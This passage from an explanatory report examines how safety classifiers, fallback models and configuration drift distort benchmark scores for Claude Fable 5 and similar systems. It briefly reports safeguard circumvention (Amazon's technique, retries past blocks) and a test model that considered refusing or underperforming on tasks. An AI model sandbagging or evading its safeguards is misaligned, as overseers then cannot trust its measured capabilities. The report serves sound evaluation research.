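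The flip rate also depends on how finely the grader sorts the answers. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal. More than half of the prompts that flipped therefore moved only between refusal and partial help.

Larsen then measured how often a single run matches the verdict from many runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run agreed with the most common label across all 20 configurations 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed and five runs as the reference, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the single run was one of those that determined the most common label. They also come from only one model, with a different grader, Llama 3.1 70B.

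The most common label can hide behaviour that matters for safety. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the majority verdict is "refuses", but a user who keeps asking will probably get help. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. At the compliance rates observed for those combinations, a user would need a median of about two attempts to get a compliant answer.

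Flips were most common where it is unclear what counts as harm. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent. For 89% of the 112 prompts in this category, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are approximate.

In 20 runs, one request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. If an exchange classifier had guarded the model and blocked only full compliance, it would have blocked three runs. A stricter classifier that also blocked partial answers would have blocked ten, and the user would have got no help in any run. A test that recorded only whether the user got help would then give the same result all 20 times, while one that separated refusals from blocks would record ten of each.

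Larsen measured refusals by the models themselves, without a separate classifier, so the study gives no flip rate for any safety layer. The models are also small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones vary as much. All the prompts were direct requests, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product normally gives its model). The study shows that evaluators can misjudge a model if they run each prompt only once at ordinary sampling temperatures, but its percentages shouldn't be used to predict the refusal behaviour of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

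### Rewording and added context

Repeating a request shows how much the verdict varies when the text stays the same. Other experiments change the text in ways that should not affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. Researchers often call this result a flip rate too, but it measures sensitivity to the input, so even a deterministic classifier can have a high one.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open-weight safety classifiers that score a model's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98. Another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe because it is below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

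Pinneri and Louizos had a language model reword a large set of answers, and counted an answer as flipped if at least one rewording changed its verdict. How often this happened depended on the original score:

| Original score | Share of answers flipped, across the six classifiers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24% to 83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

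Flips among the ambiguous answers are expected, because their scores were already near the threshold. Flips among the answers confidently rated unsafe are more worrying, because those scores had to move a long way to reach 0.5. Some of these flips may have been correct, since a rewording can soften a hateful remark. The researchers filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, but they used the same small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the rewordings and to check them.

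Training can reduce this sensitivity. When Pinneri and Louizos trained the classifiers to give similar scores to all versions of an answer, the average flip rate of the larger Granite Guardian model fell from 28% to 9%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles missing from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, where the same model's flip rate for confidently safe answers rose from 19% to 27%.

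If a classifier reads only the request, its sensitivity to wording has no effect when the request is repeated, because the wording doesn't change. But an exchange classifier also reads the model's answer, which is newly worded each time the model samples one. The model may correctly refuse in every run, and the classifier may still block one of the refusals because of its phrasing. Part of the classifier's sensitivity to wording then appears as variation between identical requests.

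Added context can have a similar effect. Many products look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models acting as safety classifiers, three from the Llama Guard family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, all at temperature 0. The study compared their verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each.

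The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the questions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the classifier, and 8.4% of verdicts on answers to the questions. On average, 72% of the flips on questions were from right to wrong, meaning that the classifier flagged a harmful question without the passages but passed it with them. A single passage caused most of the effect. Randomly chosen passages also flipped verdicts, so relevance to the question cannot be the only cause.

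If a product searches the live web, the classifier may receive different text even when the user sends an identical request. Unless the tester saves the retrieved documents, a change in the classifier's decision caused by a new document will look random.

### Two hundred calls in one task

Agents make many calls to a model, and each one gives the safety layer another opportunity to block. If every call has a block probability of p and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one block in n calls is

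1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hardly anyone would notice a 0.1% block rate in a chat, but it could interrupt about 18% of agent tasks that make 200 calls each (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), assuming each call is blocked independently.

Outsiders can't easily know the right value of p. Cunningham and colleagues report that their own version of the older pair of classifiers blocked 0.073% of real traffic, and the exchange classifier blocked 0.038%. Over 200 independent calls, those rates give a 14% and a 7% chance of at least one block. Both rates are averages over all kinds of use, and an agent that looks for security flaws could face a much higher rate from a classifier trained to detect cyberattacks.

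Blocks also tend to cluster in particular tasks, so treating them as independent is a poor assumption. The table compares four hypothetical distributions of blocks across tasks of 200 calls, all with the same average block rate of 0.1% per call. The last column gives the chance that a task that had a block in its first run will have at least one when rerun.

| How the risk is spread | Tasks with at least one block | Chance of a block on a rerun |
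|---|---|---|
| All tasks have a 0.1% risk per call | 18% | 18% |
| A fifth of tasks have a 0.5% risk per call, the rest none | 13% | 63% |
| 2% of tasks have a 5% risk per call, the rest none | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% of tasks meet a block on every call, the rest none | 0.1% | 100% |

Blocks are more predictable when the risk is concentrated in fewer tasks. In the first row, blocks add random noise to a test, and a rerun of a blocked task will usually get through. In the last two rows, the same tasks fail every time, so repeating them will not bring the score any closer to what the model could achieve without the safety layer.

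One reason for clustering is the subject of the task. An agent that analyses malware handles suspicious text from start to finish, while one that formats spreadsheets almost never does. Another reason is that agent software usually resends the earlier conversation with every call, so a file that brings the score close to the threshold on the tenth call is still in the input on the eleventh.

Kramár and colleagues at Google found that a probe that averaged over tokens could miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Their MultiMax probe instead takes the highest value that any token reaches on each of several learned measures and adds these maximums. The model processes text from left to right, so later text does not change the activations of earlier tokens. Adding text can therefore raise the score but never lower it, apart from rounding. Once the score crosses the threshold, it stays above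 it on every later call unless the agent's software drops the high-scoring passage from the conversation.

Developers also link calls on purpose. After a fallback, Anthropic's service sends later turns of the conversation to the fallback model for about an hour. OpenAI links calls through the user's account. If an account reaches certain risk levels, OpenAI may add monitoring or move it to "a more restrictive blocking configuration". For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI also makes Astra itself refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context. OpenAI says in its launch material for Astra that its safeguards have become better at handling context across conversations.

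OpenAI also gives approved security professionals more permissive access to Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same model and get different results because of their accounts, with no randomness involved.

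Account-level rules complicate safety tests in particular, because a tester may send hundreds of harmful or borderline requests in a row. If these raise the account's risk level, the safety layer will treat later requests more strictly than earlier ones, and the order of the requests will affect the score. A second team that repeats the test from a new account, or in a different order, may have a different number of requests blocked even if OpenAI has changed nothing.

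## What a score means when some requests never reach the model

When a safety layer blocks a test item, the evaluator can mark it as failed, count a fallback model's answer or leave it out. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% or 56% on the same science questions, depending on how the evaluator handled the blocked ones.

### Four scores under one name

Let b be the block rate, meaning the share of test items that the safety layer blocks. The main model has accuracy a on the items that get through, and would have had accuracy h on the blocked ones if the layer had let it answer. The fallback model has accuracy f on the blocked items. One model name can then stand for any of four scores:

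| Score | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | The main model on every item, without the safety layer | (1 − b)a + bh |
| Blocks-as-failures score | The deployed system, with zero for each blocked item | (1 − b)a |
| With-fallback score | The deployed system, including the fallback model's answers | (1 − b)a + bf |
| Unblocked-only score | The main model on the items that got through | a |

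Suppose a safety layer blocks 20 of 100 questions. The main model answers 90% of the other 80 correctly. It would have answered 40% of the blocked questions correctly, and the fallback model answers 25% of them correctly. The model score is 80%, the blocks-as-failures score is 72%, the with-fallback score is 77%, and the unblocked-only score is 90%.

The unblocked-only score leaves out every item the safety layer blocked, and it differs from the model score by b(a − h), which is 10 points here. The two agree only if the model would have done equally well on the blocked items. Classifiers block particular topics rather than random items, and those topics may be harder or easier than the rest. A longer test would not remove the bias, because the classifiers would keep blocking the same kinds of question.

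If the blocked items are easy, a score based only on the unblocked items is too low. In Caura.ai's *PeerRank · Model Evaluation* (2026), all four questions that Fable 5 returned as refusals were basic biology, such as the difference between DNA and RNA. Fable 5 would almost certainly have answered them correctly.

The same bias can arise within a single item when the classifier reads the answer. In the previous section, the model answered a borderline chemistry question with detailed steps in 10% of runs. If only detailed steps count as correct, the model score for that question is 10%. If an exchange classifier blocks every detailed answer, only the refusals and outlines remain, so the unblocked-only score is zero.

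### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released one new model in June 2026 under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same weights and additional classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic prioritized robustness and broad coverage so that it could release Fable sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

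The safeguard for AI development at first changed the model's capabilities while the model was running, so a tester would have had no blocked requests to count. By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced it with a safeguard that sends the request to a weaker model.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user. Through the API, the programming interface that most evaluators used, a blocked request returned no answer unless the developer had set up a fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also switched to Opus automatically. But it recorded the switch in a separate log event, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. Evaluators who used Claude Code as their harness had to search the logs to find out which model did each task.

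Anthropic could measure both the model and the system, and chose between them for each benchmark. In the system card's summary table, only four benchmarks have a score for both Mythos and Fable. On three, the two scores are within half a point of each other. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable's trials, and Opus finished those.

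Fable's with-fallback score is 3.7 points below the model score, a difference equal to b(h − f). Dividing 3.7 by b, which is 0.209, gives about 18, so Opus did roughly 18 points worse on the interrupted trials than Mythos would have done. Over the whole benchmark, Mythos beat Opus by only 5.3 points. Mythos may have had a larger advantage on the interrupted tasks, or switching models mid-task may have done some harm. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

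Anthropic had a few outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, examine Mythos 5, but most evaluators could test only Fable 5 and had to decide how to handle blocked requests. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published a score with the fallback turned on. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, and Opus answered in about 8% of tasks. Opus's share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work that Artificial Analysis reported separately. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back on average, so a benchmark with many science questions can have a much higher block rate than ordinary use.

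Fable would have led Opus on Humanity's Last Exam even without the fallback. Fable scored 53%, and Opus by itself scored just under 46%. If Opus answered the blocked questions with its usual accuracy, it added about four points to Fable's score, which would otherwise have been about 49%.

Vals AI, another independent testing company, added runs of Fable 5 with Opus as the fallback because the API refused so many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks as the most affected, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI also published scores that counted every block as a failure. *The Batch* reported that this lowered Fable's score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second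 place to 94th.

Agents' Last Exam gives agents long professional tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers at UC Berkeley's RDI centre and the RDI Foundation lead it, with support from Snorkel AI. They reported that Fable's classifiers intervened in about 35% of tasks, and separated these from the tasks Fable completed alone. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on tasks switched to Opus was 17.6%. Fable had often done part of the task before the switch, so this rate does not measure Opus alone.

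ProgramBench is an extreme case. An agent must write source code that behaves the same way as a compiled program, given only the program and its documentation. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task, so the company published no separate result for Fable. It did publish one for Mythos, which passed 84–93% of the hidden tests, compared with 79–88% for Opus 4.8. When the block rate is 100%, the blocks-as-failures score is zero, the with-fallback score measures only the fallback model, and there are no unblocked items to score. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that ProgramBench's own ranking still put Fable first. BestHub is a weak source, but if the report is right, the winning programs must have come from a fallback model.

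The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, did not produce a verified score for Fable in June because it did not want to expose its private test questions. Anthropic required every Fable user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

### How many GPQA questions the classifiers blocked

The two Vals AI scores for GPQA Diamond are enough for a rough estimate of the block rate. The with-fallback score minus the blocks-as-failures score is bf, so

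b × f = 93.18% − 55.56% = 37.62%

The classifiers must have blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, or 75 to 88 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The lower bound assumes that Opus, the fallback model, answered every blocked question correctly. The upper bound holds because Fable itself answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly, so those questions were not blocked. If Opus was as accurate on the blocked questions as Fable was on the others, the block rate was 40.4%, or about 80 questions.

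This is an estimate, not a figure Vals AI reported. It assumes both scores come from the same runs on all 198 questions. The score of 93.18% corresponds to 184.5 correct answers, so it must be an average over more than one run. The classifiers may have blocked slightly different questions in each run.

Opus therefore wrote about two-fifths of the answers behind a score of 93.18%. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, less than a point higher. With the fallback, the blocks barely showed in the score because GPQA has become too easy to distinguish the two models. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it. A reader who saw only the with-fallback score would have no reason to suspect that Opus had answered so many of the questions given to Fable.

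### A benchmark where most tasks fell back

On a harder benchmark, the four scores can be much further apart. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and published the number of tasks they had helped with. On SRE Bench, they helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The table compares this with Terminal-Bench 2.1. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

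| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fallback | 195 of 262 | 23 of 267 |
| Blocks-as-failures score | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| With-fallback score | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Unblocked-only score | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Possible range of the model score | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

The range comes from the two extreme cases. If Fable 5.1 would have failed every blocked task, its model score equals the blocks-as-failures score. If it would have passed them all, its model score equals the blocks-as-failures score plus the block rate.

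On Terminal-Bench, the range is less than nine points wide, so the choice of score makes a modest difference. On SRE Bench, the unblocked-only score is almost four times the blocks-as-failures score. Fable passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone, while only 32 of the 195 fallback-assisted tasks passed. The fallback models may be weaker, the blocked tasks may be harder, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from Vals AI's figures. If Fable would have done at least as well as its fallbacks on the blocked tasks, its model score is at least 22.9%. To put the score at 42%, we would also have to assume that the blocked tasks were no harder than the others.

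### Harness settings that change the score

An evaluator can get several of these scores from the same harness by changing a few settings. Inspect gives the blocks-as-failures score by default in most tests. If the evaluator lists fallback models, Inspect sends the list to Anthropic's service, which tries up to three of them in order and so gives the with-fallback score. This setting works only on Anthropic's own API, and not in batch mode. In batch mode, or on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure, Inspect shows a warning and ignores the setting. The same command can therefore produce a with-fallback score on Anthropic's API and a blocks-as-failures score on Bedrock.

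Retries can also lower the block rate. By default, Inspect's ready-made agent deepagent retries up to three times after a block, while its react agent does not retry. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being blocked, three retries reduce the chance of ending with a block to about 6%, but retries make no difference if the classifier always blocks the request. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic warn developers that resending a blocked request to the same model will trigger the block again, because the offending content is still in the conversation.

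Retries should therefore help mainly when the block depended on the model's sampled answer. But the score then includes only answers that got past the classifier, and these may be less detailed. A tester who allows retries should report how many were used, since a user who sends a request only once will be blocked more often.

Anthropic's API returns status code 200, which means success, even when it blocks a request. Caura.ai's software therefore recorded all 110 calls to Fable 5 as successful, including the four blocked biology questions, which had come back empty. Fable ranked first in reasoning but ninth of ten models on factual questions. Caura.ai found the reason for the low rank only by rerunning the questions and reading the part of the response that its software had thrown away.

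Inspect's option to fail on refusals prevents this by turning each block into an error. With the default error settings, the first block stops the evaluation. A tester can let it continue and record the failed items, but must then decide how to handle them. Averaging only the scored items gives the unblocked-only score, with the bias described above. If Inspect is also set to retry after errors, it will rerun the blocked items as it would after a server crash. Some agent software catches errors itself, and when it runs in the same process as Inspect, it can hide the block again.

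Sticky routing, which sends the turns after a block straight to the fallback model, makes it harder to count how much work the main model did. Suppose the classifiers block the tenth of an agent's 50 calls, and Opus answers that call and all the later ones. Opus has then answered 41 calls after a single block. When a call goes straight to Opus, the text of the raw response doesn't mark the switch, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists the model behind each attempt. Inspect includes the calls sent straight to Opus in its count of fallbacks for each item.

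Evaluators also use different units for that count. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, and that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1. These figures do not show that the block rate halved, because one is a share of tasks and the other is a share of tokens. In the 50-call example, the fallback rate would be 100% of tasks, 82% of calls and some other share of tokens.

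When a fallback model answers, Anthropic's API does not report which classifier blocked the first attempt. It can give a category only when the request ends in a block. A tester who wants both the score with the fallback and the reasons for the blocks has to rerun the blocked items without a fallback, and some of them may get through the second time.

Blocks can also come late in a task. The biotechnology company LatchBio, in *when it answers fable 51 is strong*, found that on most of its benchmarks more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. By then the model had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, and in many cases it had opened a file of biological data. A harness that checked only the first response would have missed these late blocks.

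### Safety scores with and without classifiers

In a safety test, a block of a harmful request counts as a success. If the layer blocks a share b of harmful requests and the model refuses a share r of the rest, the system declines

b + (1 − b)r

of them in total. A model that refuses 70% of harmful requests by itself would decline 94% of them behind a layer that blocks 80%, assuming that the model is as likely to refuse the requests that get through as any others. The weights are the same in both cases.

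This matters for the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, some with harmful requests and others with harmless ones. A model that refused everything would do badly on the harmless requests, but the index gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as political bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

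Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, with whatever safety layers those services include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. That makes sense, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the classifiers, while a customer of a commercial service cannot switch them off.

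But the index cannot show whether a commercial developer has trained its model to refuse more reliably than an open-weight developer has. A commercial model could rank higher entirely because of its classifiers. A company also cannot use the ranking to judge how safe an open-weight model would be behind the company's own classifier. The launch article does discuss separately whether a refusal came from the API or from the model, but a single score cannot show this.

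MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, handles this by listing a model with and without a safety layer as two separate systems. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large both get the grade "Fair" through the plain API and "Good" with output moderation. Readers can see that the safety layer made the difference because each entry's name includes it.

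### Measuring the model or the system

People who want to measure the model without its safety layer often worry about what malicious people could do with the model. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails, because these would be closer to the models' true capabilities. An attacker may find a way around the classifiers or steal the weights, and a system score would not show what the attacker would gain. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated and well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, although the company did not believe that such states were prioritizing this.

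Removing the safety layer does not stop the model itself from refusing requests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes between access to the ordinary API, access with the filters disabled, and access to a "helpful-only" model, which has no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for much of its testing on chemical and biological weapons. This version still considered refusing or doing less than its best on a small fraction of the tasks, although Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions. A low score from a model with its filters disabled may therefore be due more to unwillingness than to inability.

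A model score also lasts longer, because the weights stay the same when the developer retunes the classifiers. A second team with the same access could still check the result. *The Batch* describes any score for the full system as a moving target because of this retuning.

The argument for measuring the system is that the system is what people use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that a score without the classifiers "describes a version of Claude Fable 5 the public can't reach". In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus because the classifiers sent the work to Opus. A company that chose Fable for security research because of Mythos's scores would be disappointed. Someone who used those scores to assess what an ordinary customer could do with Fable would overestimate the danger, unless the customer could get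 past the classifiers.

By November 2026, however, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For organisations that are granted access, the Mythos score describes the product they use.

Anyone with an account can test a commercial model with its safety layer, but only the developer and the testers it selects can test the model without it. Outsiders could not verify most of the results Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.

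An evaluator can serve both purposes better by publishing the block rate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, asked for a "hit safeguard %" next to each benchmark result. From the block rate and the blocks-as-failures score, readers can work out the range in which the model score must fall, apart from chance variation. When the classifiers block 2% of items, the range is two points wide and the dispute hardly matters. When they block three-quarters, as on SRE Bench, outsiders can learn how the product performs but very little about the model. Only tests without the safety layer can show them more.

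### How evaluators score Claude Fable 5.2

Artificial Analysis still uses the with-fallback score, but now says so in the model's name. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback" and gives it 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the 74 models compared. The similarity to Fable 5's 64.9 in June is a coincidence, because the index now uses different evaluations.

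The default fallback model now depends on why a request was blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that blocked requests about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development currently go to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback. The f in the formula is therefore an average over different models and depends on which classifiers a benchmark triggers.

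The apps and the API still behave differently. The apps switch to Opus automatically unless the user turns this off, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. The classifiers also check files, web results and anything else the model reads, so a document an agent opens can trigger a block even if the test question is harmless.

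Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers block a large fraction of such requests. On a biology benchmark, a high score for "Claude Fable 5.2 with default fallback" could come mostly from Opus 5's answers.

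## When the safety layer changes but the model's name does not

Between June 9 and August 7, 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at least three times without changing the model's name. Scores from June and late August come from different systems, although a leaderboard could list both as "Claude Fable 5".

Drift is a change in a deployed system that its name or version label does not show. The developer may announce the change, as Anthropic did with these changes, but someone who finds an old score usually sees only the name. New model weights, a rewritten system prompt, different servers or a retuned safety layer can all cause drift.

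Repeating a test on one day measures random variation but cannot detect later changes to the system. If a system blocks requests with probability p and a tester runs n independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 36%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 trials and 0.15 for 100,000. Both tests estimate the rate only on the day they are run. If the developer cuts the rate to 5% the following week, both results are outdated, but the larger test's result looks more reliable because its standard error is smaller.

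To detect drift, the tester has to rerun the same test on a later date. The tester also needs to know how much results vary from day to day when the developer has changed nothing, because server traffic and the account's history can affect scores.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Most of its safeguards notified users when they sent a request to Claude Opus 4.8.

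Under the safeguard against using Fable to develop frontier AI, the model still answered these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user could not see (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic overall, but the affected requests came from people building AI systems, many of whom also evaluate models.

After complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic said on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that, from that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason. A researcher who tested Fable's machine-learning skills on launch day could have received weakened answers with no sign of it in the log. If the same test had been run in July, the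 log would have shown fallbacks.

On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way to make Fable search for software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

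Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

The next change loosened the safeguards instead. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains how the company narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and asked experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable, while those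 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

By then those fallbacks went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so a with-fallback score could change even if the classifiers blocked the same questions as before.

Anthropic published the dates of the July and August changes, which is more than many developers do. But neither post gives the new classifier a version number that an evaluator could report with a score.

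### A block rate from June

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test from June that used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one to Fable 5 through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter. The safety layer blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

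| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The write-up begins with a caveat that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so the rates apply to one configuration at one point in time.

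All 43 blocks fell in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology. If the August update removed 85% of them, a rerun would find six or seven blocks, or about 5%. The real number could well be higher, since Fable still falls back when asked about virology and Anthropic measured the 85% on its own products, not on exam questions. The July classifier may also have changed the count for computer security, which was zero.

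A rerun that found 5% would not show that the June tester had made a mistake. The write-up lists the code and files containing the questions and outcomes, so another team could repeat every step on its own side, but that team could not restore the June classifier. High-school biology illustrates the difference between repeatability and reproducibility. A count of 15 out of 15 suggests that the result would hardly vary from one run to the next, but schoolwork was among the subjects Anthropic set out to unblock in August.

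### Mercor's scores before and after the July classifier

Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 in June and again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these scores:

| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional-services agent tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

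Fable's overall score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, dropped by roughly ten points, but it kept first place with 54.8%. Almost all of the drop came from observability tasks, in which the model must find faults using the kind of data that running software produces.

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That explanation fits the pattern, since Anthropic had said the classifier would affect debugging, and the observability tasks are debugging tasks. If the model had become generally worse, its scores on professional-services work should have fallen too. Chance may account for part of the drop.

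If the classifier caused the whole drop, it must have diverted at least 19.3% of the observability tasks. Diverting an extra share Δb of these tasks lowers the score by Δb × (h − f), where h and f are again the success rates of Fable and the fallback on them, and h − f cannot be more than 100%.

The true share would probably be much larger. In June, Fable led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it had the same lead on the diverted tasks, the classifier would have had to divert nearly all the observability tasks to lower the score this much. It may have done so, but switching models partway through a task may also lower the score by itself, or something else may have changed between June and July. A count of the diverted requests would help settle the question.

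In the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls users insisting in July that Fable had become "dumber". An outside benchmarking company then took a day to trace the change to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Why a later team needs to identify the configuration

These cases support a general argument about reproducibility:

1. A later team can reproduce a result only if it can identify the configuration that produced it.
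2. The safety layer is part of the configuration.
3. Developers often do not publish which version of the safety layer is running.
4. When a later team gets a different result, it therefore cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the system has changed.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) formalize the first premise. They treat a model name as an identifier i. In a context c, such as a particular date, region or type of account, the name leads to a configuration r(i; c). The name is stable over a set of contexts C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim about the system is "bound" if the name is stable over all the contexts in which people will use the claim, and "unbound" otherwise.

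On the afternoon of the June test, the name "Fable 5" may have been enough to identify the system said to block 36% of those MMLU questions. Someone who reads the claim in September can no longer identify that system by name, though the claim may still be true of it. Conventional software avoids this problem because a published version does not change. A security notice can list the affected versions of a program, and anyone can check whether they have one of them.

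The first premise is too strong. Mercor's score for professional-services tasks barely moved between June and July, although the configuration had changed. A result can stay the same when the changes are to parts of the system it doesn't depend on, so a later team needs to identify only the parts that could affect it. A new biology classifier should make no difference to a test of econometrics. But evaluators can't always guess which parts matter, and few would have expected a cybersecurity classifier to affect routine debugging. The stable score also shows that two matching results are weak evidence that the system stayed the same.

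The second premise is hard to dispute because Opus 4.8 answered every question in the MMLU test, while Fable's safety layer blocked 36% of them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names both undisclosed system properties and changes over time as threats to replication. OpenAI goes further than most developers by returning a "system fingerprint", a short code meant to identify the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to identify a configuration, not even the dated snapshots, which customers choose because they expect them to stay the same.

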